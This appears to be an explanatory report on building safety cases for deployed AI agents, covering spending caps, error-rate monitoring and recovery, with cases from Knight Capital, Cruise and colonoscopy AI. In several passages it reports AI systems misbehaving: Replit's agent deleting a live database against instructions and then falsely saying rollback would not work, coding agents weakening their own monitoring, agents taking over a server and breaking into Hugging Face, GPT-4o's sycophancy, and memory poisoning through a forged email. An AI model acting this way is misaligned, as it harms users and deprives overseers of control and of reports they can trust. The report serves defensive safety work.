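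Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Its servers still held Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough.

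The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $115 per trade, so a limit on the size of single orders would hardly have helped.

Knight had several limits and a monitoring tool, but none of them stopped the orders:

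| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover these 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up | Knight had not connected it to any automatic block |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that were still outstanding |
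| A screen showing the firm's positions | It raised no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |

The $2 million limit, the most frustrating of these, was on record, but no automated system enforced it. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. A system that blocked new orders at $2 million might have stopped the router within about a second.

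Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, so detection was not the main problem. Knight's systems had also sent employees 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, starting at 8:01 that morning, though nobody had designed these as alerts. Staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Harm per hour can therefore rise during the response, so a drafter can't use the rate at the start of an incident as the maximum.

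The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required the kind of limit that Knight lacked. Brokers with direct access to the market must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, in the aggregate for each customer and for the firm. The controls must also block duplicate orders and orders with erroneous prices or sizes. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Each firm chooses its own thresholds, but the controls must block orders before they reach the market, whereas Knight's screen showed trades only after they had happened.

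According to the SEC, Knight's initial review of its controls under this rule mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and called the case the first enforcement action under the rule.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

An instruction in an agent's prompt to spend no more than £8,000 an hour limits spending only if the agent follows it, so it isn't a cap. A reviewer needs to know which system enforces the limit and who can change it.

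The best evidence that a spending or rate cap works comes from a serious attempt to break it. A tester uses the agent's own credentials to place orders up to the limit, and then one more. She sends many orders at once, because a system that checks the total before it has recorded the last order can let through several that together exceed the cap. She tries to raise the cap with the same credentials. Then she switches off the counter that tracks the total, to see whether orders stop or go through unchecked. The safety case should include the results, along with a record of everyone who can change the cap and every change to it.

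Narrow permissions limit harm by removing some actions. If the restaurant chain's agent can order only from 30 approved suppliers, it can't pay a fraudster who isn't one of them. The evidence is the access system's list of permissions, plus failed attempts to exceed them. The tester also has to look for indirect routes, because an agent that can't add a supplier might be able to edit a script that can. OpenAI's coding agents weakened their own monitoring in October while doing routine engineering work, and an agent could weaken a cap in the same way if the cap is stored in code it is allowed to edit.

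People can also loosen limits gradually. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published frameworks describe the controls that enforce access rules and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes those rules. Code review is the only later check, and reviewers consider each change separately. If a company raises a cap by 5% a month, every step looks minor, but after a year the cap is about 80% higher. The same documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment but no one who can narrow it. The companies may have people in these roles whom they haven't disclosed, and a safety case should name them.

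Developers limit how fast data can leave their systems to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy to run the model. Anthropic announced such limits with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The weights are very large, so stealing them over a slow connection takes a long time. In the design Anthropic described, security systems can block traffic when unusual use of the connection suggests a theft. The company expected eventually to set the rate so low that a thief would have great difficulty finishing before anyone noticed. The limit on how much a thief can copy is therefore conditional, because it depends on how quickly the theft is detected and stopped.

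*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the protected area, even if nobody detects the theft. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day. Copying all of them would take 1,000 days. The hardware would therefore prevent a complete theft for one year without any detection, but not for four years, so it supports a bounding claim only for a stated period.

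Capping the total amount of data that leaves a data centre is simpler. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes. But the cap must leave room for the model's answers to its users. The paper proposes compressing these answers, which would allow a tighter cap because text generally compresses better than weights do.

To test such a cap, someone with full control of the servers should try to send out more than the limit. The cap has to be on a separate device whose settings those servers can't reach, and it has to cover every way out, including backups and maintenance connections. People may still need to change the limit. Anthropic's report on its 2025 protections lists formal change management and two-person authorization among the company's security measures. Two-person approval would stop an agent with one employee's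 credentials from raising the cap by itself.

Staged release limits how many people a faulty version can affect. A company with 200,000 users might give a new version to 1% of them for two weeks. If a failure harms only the person using the system, at most 2,000 people can be harmed in that time. The evidence for this limit is that a separate program decides who gets the new version, that the model can't change this program's settings, and that logs record no more than 2,000 users on the new version. A named person should also have to approve each increase. If the software widens the release automatically whenever no alarm has sounded, the limit again depends on detection.

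A first stage without a serious failure doesn't show that the next will be safe. If 2,000 users have had no serious failures, the rule of three implies that the rate could still be about one in 670, which would mean 300 people once everyone has the new version. Some systems also affect people who never use them, for instance by sending emails to strangers or trading shares.

Knight also introduced its new software in stages, on a few servers at a time over several days. But the trading programme that used it didn't begin until 1 August, so the early stages never tested it on real orders for that programme. A staged release protects only if early users exercise the functions that could fail.

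### Monitoring the error rate

Some failures never cause a sudden loss. For example, a model may become slightly less accurate because the cases it handles have changed. To put a response time into the formula for such a failure, the operator needs to know how long it takes to notice the change.

Running a statistical test on a sample of decisions every day is very likely to raise a false alarm within a year, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance again each day. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

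*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method for monitoring a model's error rate that limits the chance of a false alarm. Before release, the operator tests the model on cases with known answers and calculates an upper limit for its error rate. After release, she calculates a lower limit for the average error rate so far and updates it whenever she learns a correct answer. She gets an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true error rate never rises by more than that tolerance, the probability of ever getting an alarm is at most, say, 5%, however often she checks.

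The reason this is possible is easiest to see in a version based on betting, which Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) used in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. Imagine that the highest acceptable error rate is 10%, and that a statistician starts with £1 and bets on each checked decision that the true rate is higher. An error multiplies her money by 2.8, and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the bet is fair:

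0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. If she raises the alarm when she reaches £20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if she plays forever. If the error rate is really 30%, she can expect to reach £20 after about 20 decisions.

For a new error rate r, and with the best size of bet for that rate, the number of checked decisions she needs is roughly

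ln(20) / [r × ln(r/0.1) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/0.9)]

| New error rate | Checked decisions before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 20 |
| 20% | about 70 |
| 15% | about 250 |
| 11% | about 5,500 |

Small increases therefore take far longer to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay grows as the rise in expected loss gets smaller.

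These methods guarantee a low rate of false alarms, but they don't guarantee that the operator will notice a harmful change by any particular time, and they set no maximum on the harm done before she does. They can supply a typical response time for a bounding claim, but not the longest one.

Averaging the error rate since release can delay the alarm further. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of its first 1,000 decisions, and the rate then jumps to 25%. The average takes about 333 more decisions to pass 10%. If the jump came after 10,000 decisions, the average would take about 3,333 more, so a longer good record means a longer delay. Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead of this average.

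Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, measured the delay between passing the error limit and raising an alarm for a language model answering exam-style questions. At each step they had one question with a known answer and 15 that another AI model graded, and they used the known answers to correct for the grader's mistakes. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for the older method that used only the known answers. The model still handled about 3,500 questions during that delay, even though the researchers generally accepted a false-alarm probability of up to 25%.

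The guarantee also depends on Podkopaev and Ramdas's assumptions that the checked cases are independent of one another and that the loss from any one case has a known maximum. In real use, one decision often affects the next. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tried a related monitor on weather, traffic and electricity forecasts. It should have raised an alarm in at most about seven of 135 runs, but it did so in all 135. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes in the data. But the whole system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without any such change. When Han and Qu gave the monitor independent random numbers instead, it raised alarms in at most one in 60 runs.

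One forecasting system adjusted itself as it ran, and each alarm triggered further adjustments. During one disturbance in the weather data, these adjustments made one model's error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor. This was only one set-up, but an operator can easily repeat the check by running the whole system on data with no change in it and counting the alarms.

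### When the answers come late

All these methods need labels, which are verified answers showing whether the model was right. Labels can be expensive, and an operator who checks one decision in 100 may wait 99 decisions after a change before seeing any evidence of it. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that no method of choosing which cases to check can avoid this wait if it relies only on the results of earlier checks.

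An operator can shorten the wait by checking more cases whenever the inputs start to look different, but different inputs aren't necessarily harder. When Cao applied a model trained on Californian income data elsewhere, the inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, DC, and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An operator would have had to run extra checks in both places to learn that only South Dakota had a problem.

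In other cases the answer exists but arrives late. A bank may not learn that a card payment was fraudulent until the customer complains days or weeks later, and a hospital may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right. Solozobov calls this delay the blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). It adds to the response time. If a faulty fraud model costs a bank £2,000 a day and the labels take 60 days to arrive, the bank loses £120,000 before it has the first evidence of a fault.

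During the blind period, the bank can monitor only the payments and the model's scores. In Solozobov's tests on about 590,000 transactions, this monitoring detected all the simulated changes that altered the inputs and none of those that left them the same. Tuning cannot fix this, because the monitor cannot detect a fraudulent payment that looks exactly like an honest one, and criminals have good reason to make such payments.

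Some operators use an AI model as a judge to supply labels immediately, but the judge can change too. If its provider updates it and it becomes more lenient, the measured error rate falls even though the deployed model is as bad as before. Operators therefore still need some cases with answers that people have verified to test the judge.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas use "risk" to mean expected loss, the average over many cases. A limit on expected loss does not limit the worst case. Suppose one agent wastes £1 on every action, and another wastes nothing except on one action in a million, which costs £1 million. Both lose £1 per action on average. An operator would notice the first agent's losses within minutes, but would have about a 90% chance of seeing no loss in the second agent's first 100,000 actions.

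The restaurant chain could make the same mistake when it adds up its losses. If the average loss is 50p an order, it can expect to lose £50,000 over 100,000 orders. With a maximum order of £500, it could lose up to £50 million. The £50,000 estimate is useful for planning and for deciding whether the agent is worth having, but a safety case that claimed the loss "cannot exceed £50,000" would understate the maximum by a factor of 1,000.

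Monitoring the average loss also depends on having a maximum loss for each case. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that without a maximum, even a large sample gives little information about the true average, because a single enormous loss could change it completely. They mention financial losses as a case where assuming a maximum may not be reasonable. For an agent that spends money, a cap on each action provides this maximum, which the operator needs both to limit the worst case and to estimate the average reliably.

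### Harms that caps miss

If a company gives each of its 1,000 AI agents a budget of £100, no single agent can do much damage, but together they can spend £100,000. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the company should expect about ten failures and a loss of £1,000. If instead there is a 1% chance of a bad update that makes them all fail together, the expected loss is still £1,000, but the company has a 1% chance of losing the full £100,000. Agents may also go wrong together without a bad update, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared what they learned.

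The company needs a limit on the total as well as on each agent, as the market access rule requires for brokers. All the agents must draw on one shared budget, and the payment system must reserve the money before each purchase so that two agents can't spend the same last £100. The company must also prevent an agent from getting around its limit by starting new agents with their own budgets.

Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. A support agent that may look up one customer's record at a time could read the whole customer database in 50,000 lookups, each of them allowed. The company can deal with this by counting how many different customers' records the agent reads in a week. It can also compare all of an agent's permissions with the approved list every month, instead of judging each change separately. But the company can only count progress towards a forbidden result that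 somebody has thought of. If nobody foresaw that an agent could work out a secret by combining several harmless documents, there will be no counter for it.

Slow harms are even harder to bound. A hospital might use software to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and the software might rate one group as slightly less urgent than they are. Most of them would wait ten minutes longer and come to no harm, but a few would get worse, and one might die who would otherwise have lived. The hospital could count extra minutes, missed diagnoses or deaths, but there is no agreed way to add these together, so there is no obvious total to cap.

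The hospital would also have trouble noticing. If the group makes up 10% of patients, and the software's error rate for them doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%. By the earlier calculation, the hospital would need about 5,500 checked cases to detect this. If it monitored the group separately, it would need only about 70 cases from that group, or roughly 700 patients overall. But it would have to know which group to monitor. To monitor 20 groups while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, it would need about twice as many cases from each.

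All these numbers depend on knowing how urgent each patient's condition really was. The hospital may find out only months later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital. The software can also affect the records the hospital would use to check its ratings, because doctors who see a low rating may examine the patient less thoroughly and miss the problem too.

A hospital that can't measure the harm can still limit the number of people exposed to it. It might let the software rate no more than 2,000 patients before independent doctors review a sample from every group, and return to the old procedure if the review doesn't happen. The hospital can enforce this limit even if nobody notices a problem. But the safety case should describe it as a limit on patients rather than on harm.

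Finally, a single action can do irreversible harm without coming near any cap. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, so an agent can send it out through even the slowest connection. The owner can then replace the key but can't make the old one secret again. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) acknowledges that slowing the flow of data may prevent the theft of a whole model but not the loss of small secrets. The only useful limit for the key is zero, so the bounding claim becomes a prevention claim that the agent has no access to the key.

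## The claim that the system can be restored

Anyone who claims that a system has recovered has to specify what they mean. For example, an operator that has replaced a leaked encryption key might claim to have "recovered" from the leak. This could mean that the service is running, that its data are sound, that the weakness that allowed the leak is gone, or that customers have received some remedy if a thief read their messages.

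### Four kinds of recovery

Suppose a dental practice lets an AI agent manage its appointments. At 2 p.m., the agent receives a badly worded instruction about unconfirmed bookings and begins cancelling confirmed ones. By the time the receptionist notices at 4:30, the agent has cancelled 60 appointments and written to all the patients.

She switches the agent off and takes bookings by phone, so the service is running again within minutes, though the calendar is full of gaps. At 5:15 a technician restores the calendar from a backup, but 60 patients still believe they don't have an appointment. The agent would also make the same mistake if switched on again, because the instruction hasn't changed. The next day the practice removes the cause by rewriting the instruction, and tests the agent with the new version. Helping the patients takes longest. Staff phone them, find new times for those who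 have made other plans, and reimburse one who paid for emergency treatment elsewhere.

Each of these results needs its own evidence:

| What the practice restores | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The booking service | Timed drills, some of them unannounced and on busy days | Staff may be working from damaged data |
| The calendar | A full restore from a real backup, which staff compare with a separate record | The backup may already contain the damage |
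| An agent without the fault | Tests on the original case, on variations of it and on ordinary work | The same fault may survive in another rule or program |
| The patients' position | Records of how many patients staff identified, reached and compensated, and how long it took | Nobody may have identified some of the patients |

Published plans for AI incidents tend to focus on restoring the service and fixing the cause. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes an incident response framework for deployed models in which recovery means restoring normal operations, fixing the underlying problem, checking that the model works and recording the lessons. A company could do all of this well without contacting anyone harmed by the incident.

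Engineers use two measures for services and data. One is recovery time, which, like response time, runs from the failure itself until the restored function works. The calendar failed at 2:00 and worked correctly again at 5:15, so its recovery time was three and a quarter hours.

The recovery point is the time to which a restore returns the data. Everything people entered after it is lost unless they can enter it again. If the practice backs up its calendar only at 2 a.m., it loses the whole day's bookings, including the correct ones. Even with hourly backups, it loses more than three hours of work, because the copies from 3 and 4 p.m. already contain wrong cancellations and the technician has to use the last copy from before the failure. A claim that the practice "never loses more than an hour of work" would be false, even though every backup ran on time.

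Recovery is harder when a fault goes unnoticed for a long time. If the practice keeps its backups for 14 days and the agent has been entering wrong allergy notes for three weeks, every backup contains wrong notes. Backups must go back further than the longest time a fault can go unnoticed, so this recovery claim depends on a detection claim.

Drills produce evidence slowly, as they do for detection. A practice that holds four a year would need almost 15 years to record the 59 consecutive successes needed to support a 95% claim. In most safety cases, the recovery claim will therefore rest on a few drills and an argument that the next failure will resemble those drills.

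### The ChatGPT rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
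| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving; late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The 24 hours cover only the rollback itself. Users had the previous version back about four days after the release was complete, and OpenAI spent about half of that time discovering the problem. The system prompt change mattered because it reduced the harm a day or more before the rollback was finished.

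Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user data instead. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The trial with a few users did not reveal the problem because OpenAI measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

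This is close to the easiest case of recovery for a deployed model, because OpenAI still had the old version, knew from experience how it behaved, and needed nobody's permission to restore it. The rollback still took a day because the company was trying to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI restored the old model before it was sure what had caused the sycophancy, and removing the cause was a separate task. Its early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the numbers look good.

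None of this helped users who had already acted on the model's advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but its account of the incident mentions no attempt to find people the update had harmed. Finding them would have been hard, because a person who quit a job on the model's advice may never connect the decision with a software update.

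### Reversing an agent's work

The operator of a chatbot can largely complete the technical side of recovery by replacing the model. An agent also changes files, databases and accounts, and replacing the model does not undo those changes.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but it worked when Lemkin tried it.

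Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly that the company had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click. Replit also began to separate the databases its agent uses for development from live ones. Lemkin got his data back because the platform held a copy that the agent had not destroyed. But he nearly didn't look for it, because he was relying on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether it could be repaired. An operator needs to be able to find out what backups exist from a person or a separate program, and a safety case shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of the damage.

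When no single backup covers everything the agent has touched, the operator has to reverse its work in steps:

1. Before each action, record what the agent is about to do and the state it will change, in a log that the agent can't edit.
2. When something goes wrong, stop the agent, along with any programs it has started and any tasks it has scheduled.
3. Find everything that its actions affected, including copies and reports that other people or programs made from the results.
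4. Undo each action, or compensate for it if it can't be undone, normally starting with the latest.
5. Check the result against a record that the agent didn't produce.

The order in which the system undoes an agent's actions matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a folder and then moved a file into it, deleting the folder first would delete the file too. *POLAR* (2026) traces today's methods for agents to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. In this pattern, engineers break a long job into steps and pair each step with a compensating one, such as a refund for a payment. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

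Sometimes nobody knows whether an action happened. If the agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank confirms it, resending it may pay the supplier twice, and reversing it may "refund" money that never left. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts blindly repeating the action with reconciliation, in which the action stays marked as uncertain until the service provides evidence. Reconciliation slows recovery, so a claimed recovery time should include the wait for that evidence.

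Undoing an action exactly is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The dental practice can meet the first two conditions for its calendar, but it fails the last one for every patient who has read a cancellation letter. It can only compensate those patients with an apology and a new appointment. Compensation still leaves things different from how they were before the action, and somebody has to decide whether that difference is acceptable.

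Restoring a saved version can also erase other people's work. Suppose the agent damages a shared document at 10:00, a colleague adds two pages at 11:00, and the operator restores the 9:59 version at noon. This removes both the damage and the colleague's two pages. Waghmare and Sufi tested three recovery methods for this problem on small text files. Restoring the whole saved file brought back the original text but erased any later work. Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the damage avoided this loss, but left the damage in place when somebody had. A merge, which combines the saved version with later changes, restored the original text and kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

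They found the same problem in databases. Deleting a table that the agent had created could also delete a row that somebody else had since added, leaving the database exactly as it was before the agent acted. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have passed this as a perfect recovery. The operator therefore has to verify that the agent's changes are gone and that everyone else's are still there.

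Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they placed 31 in the class that allows exact restoration and 115 in the most severe class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. They prepared these draft labels with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 "exactly restorable" tools, he ended up with only two tools in that class. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so his review is weak evidence about any particular tool. But it suggests that even the people who wrote the definitions can't easily tell which actions an operator can undo, partly because the answer depends on who might have seen the result and who has permission to reverse it.

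### Undo systems and their results

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested whether agents could repair harm that had already occurred. Across 50 scenarios, ordinary agents did poorly, with fixes that were slow, unsafe or not what people wanted. Guiding the agents by human preferences improved the results considerably. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) leaves the recovery decision to software instead of the model. The software logs the agent's actions and undoes them in reverse order when the task can no longer be completed, for example because a late step failed after several earlier ones had succeeded.

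*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rolls back changes both on the agent's own machine and in the outside services it uses. On the machine, Planarian takes snapshots of files and running programs, storing only what has changed since the last snapshot. It can't take snapshots of an outside service, so it records how to reverse each change. For example, when an agent alters a remote database, Planarian saves the original rows as part of the same operation. To roll back, it restores the snapshot and carries out the recorded reversals. It also reports the current state to the agent, because the agent's history still describes actions whose effects no longer exist.

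In tests on system and database administration, the method added 1% to 3% to the time that tasks took, so being able to undo an agent's work may slow it only slightly. Guo and colleagues also report that an agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high when it could return to earlier points and try again, but this measures how well the agent explores rather than how well an operator can repair harm. The method works only for supported operations, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that it also depends on a compensating action existing and succeeding. If a remote service rejected the reversal, the machine's state would no longer match the service's.

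Another approach is to delay irreversible actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes on a shadow copy and holds its messages and other outward actions in an outbox. The system checks the task as a whole before it releases anything. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to a shared channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and only the whole sequence shows that the message might leak the key.

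In tests on 45 risky tasks, an agent with no protection broke the rules on all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, while Cordon stopped all 45. Rolling back took a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work afterwards in all 15 checks.

The 45 successes support a prevention claim, since Cordon held the harmful actions back before they had any effect outside. The rollback is fast because it discards changes that nobody outside has seen. By the rule of three, the 15 successful checks are consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in five. The timings also exclude the time people spent approving actions, although waiting for approval may be the main drawback of such a system. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it and help with compensation.

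Delay still helps an operator who wants to make a recovery claim. If the dental practice had held all the agent's letters for three hours, the first would not have left until 5 p.m., half an hour after the receptionist noticed the problem. All 60 would still have been unsent at that point, and restoring the calendar would have reversed nearly all of the harm. However, the delay would also make every correct letter arrive three hours later.

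### A blocked event and a repaired cause

Some agents save notes in a memory, turn successful work into reusable rules, and pass both on to other agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, calls such agents self-evolving. Recovery is harder with these agents because a mistake can remain in several places after someone has dealt with its first effect.

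Suppose the dental practice's agent reads a forged email saying that the practice no longer treats patients of a certain insurer, and saves this as a fact. A week later it tries to cancel one of those patients' appointments. A monitor blocks the cancellation, but the false fact is still in the agent's memory and will cause another attempt. Staff can repair the memory by finding and deleting the false fact. But by then the agent may have written a booking rule based on it, mentioned it in a guide for new staff, and shared the rule with an agent at a sister practice, and deleting the original note changes none of these.

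Blocking the event, repairing the memory and repairing what the agent later derived from it therefore each need their own evidence. Chen and colleagues explain in their survey that an attacker needs only one working route, whereas a repair has to cover every place where the false information could become active again. Most of the research they reviewed concerns what gets into an agent's memory, what the agent retrieves from it and how to contain the immediate damage. They found little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad memory, or on how agents behave after they start learning again.

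A score for blocked attacks can't show that a system has been restored, because an operator can block an attack without repairing its cause. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI repaired a server that its agents had taken over, but the agents were back on the internet within days. To support a claim that it has removed a cause, an operator has to run the repaired system for a while and check whether the behaviour returns.

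The dental practice could test its repair procedure by planting a harmless false fact, such as the wrong colour for the waiting-room door. After a month of normal work, somebody who doesn't know where the fact has spread tries to remove it. The practice then lets the agent keep learning for another month and searches for the wrong colour in its answers, its rules and the documents it has written. Any place where the colour appears is one the procedure missed. This tests only the routes that a harmless fact takes, but it would show whether the practice can trace anything at all.

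### When the safe state is unsafe

Recovery plans often include a safe state that the system should reach by itself when something goes wrong. For a driverless car, this usually means stopping somewhere out of traffic.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

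In the recall notice it filed with the US road safety regulator the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, since a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The manoeuvre worked as its designers intended, but a person was under the car, so the safe thing to do was to stay still.

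A safe state is safe only under certain conditions, and the system has to recognise whether they hold. It has to do this just after a failure, when its sensors may be damaged and its assessment of events is least reliable. Testing whether a car can pull over smoothly after a fault does not test whether it correctly decides when to pull over. A safety case needs separate tests of that decision, including cases where the system has misinterpreted what just happened. It should also treat the recovery action as a possible hazard. For example, an AI agent that wrongly concludes that data are corrupt and restores a backup would damage sound data.

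California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software and reached a settlement with the woman, but its public driverless service never reopened, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Cruise could correct its software within weeks, but restoring the service depended on regulators, customers and owners, and engineering drills do not measure how long they will take.

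### Falling back to people

Many operators plan to have people take over if the AI fails. This works only if enough people are available and they can still do the job.

If staff are meant to take over when an AI system fails, there must be enough of them to do its work. This is easy to overlook, though simple to check. Suppose an insurer's AI answers 900 of its 1,000 calls a day and four employees answer the other 100. If the AI stops, the employees can still answer only 100 calls, so the insurer has a tenth of its service and the backlog grows by 900 calls a day. A claim that "staff take over within five minutes" would be true but misleading. It should specify how many calls they can handle and for how long.

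Skill is harder to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Randomised trials had found that this rate rises when AI highlights suspicious growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use such AI perform without it.

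Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether it was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors who carried them out had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

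If the AI caused this, one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors would have found before. The researchers suggest that people who get used to such help become less attentive and less motivated without it. But the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and other things changed in the same months:

- The centres were much busier. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors could explain the fall.
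- The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks it likely that the adjustment did not remove the whole effect of this.
- Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou regards this as important because a quicker examination could find fewer adenomas.
- Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

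The study's other results are also less alarming. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed. In examinations with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same centres achieved before they had any AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would produce this pattern if it lowered detection both with and without the AI. But a real loss of attention could also have carried over into the AI-assisted examinations, so the figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

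A Norwegian trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
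|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase, and all of them gained months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

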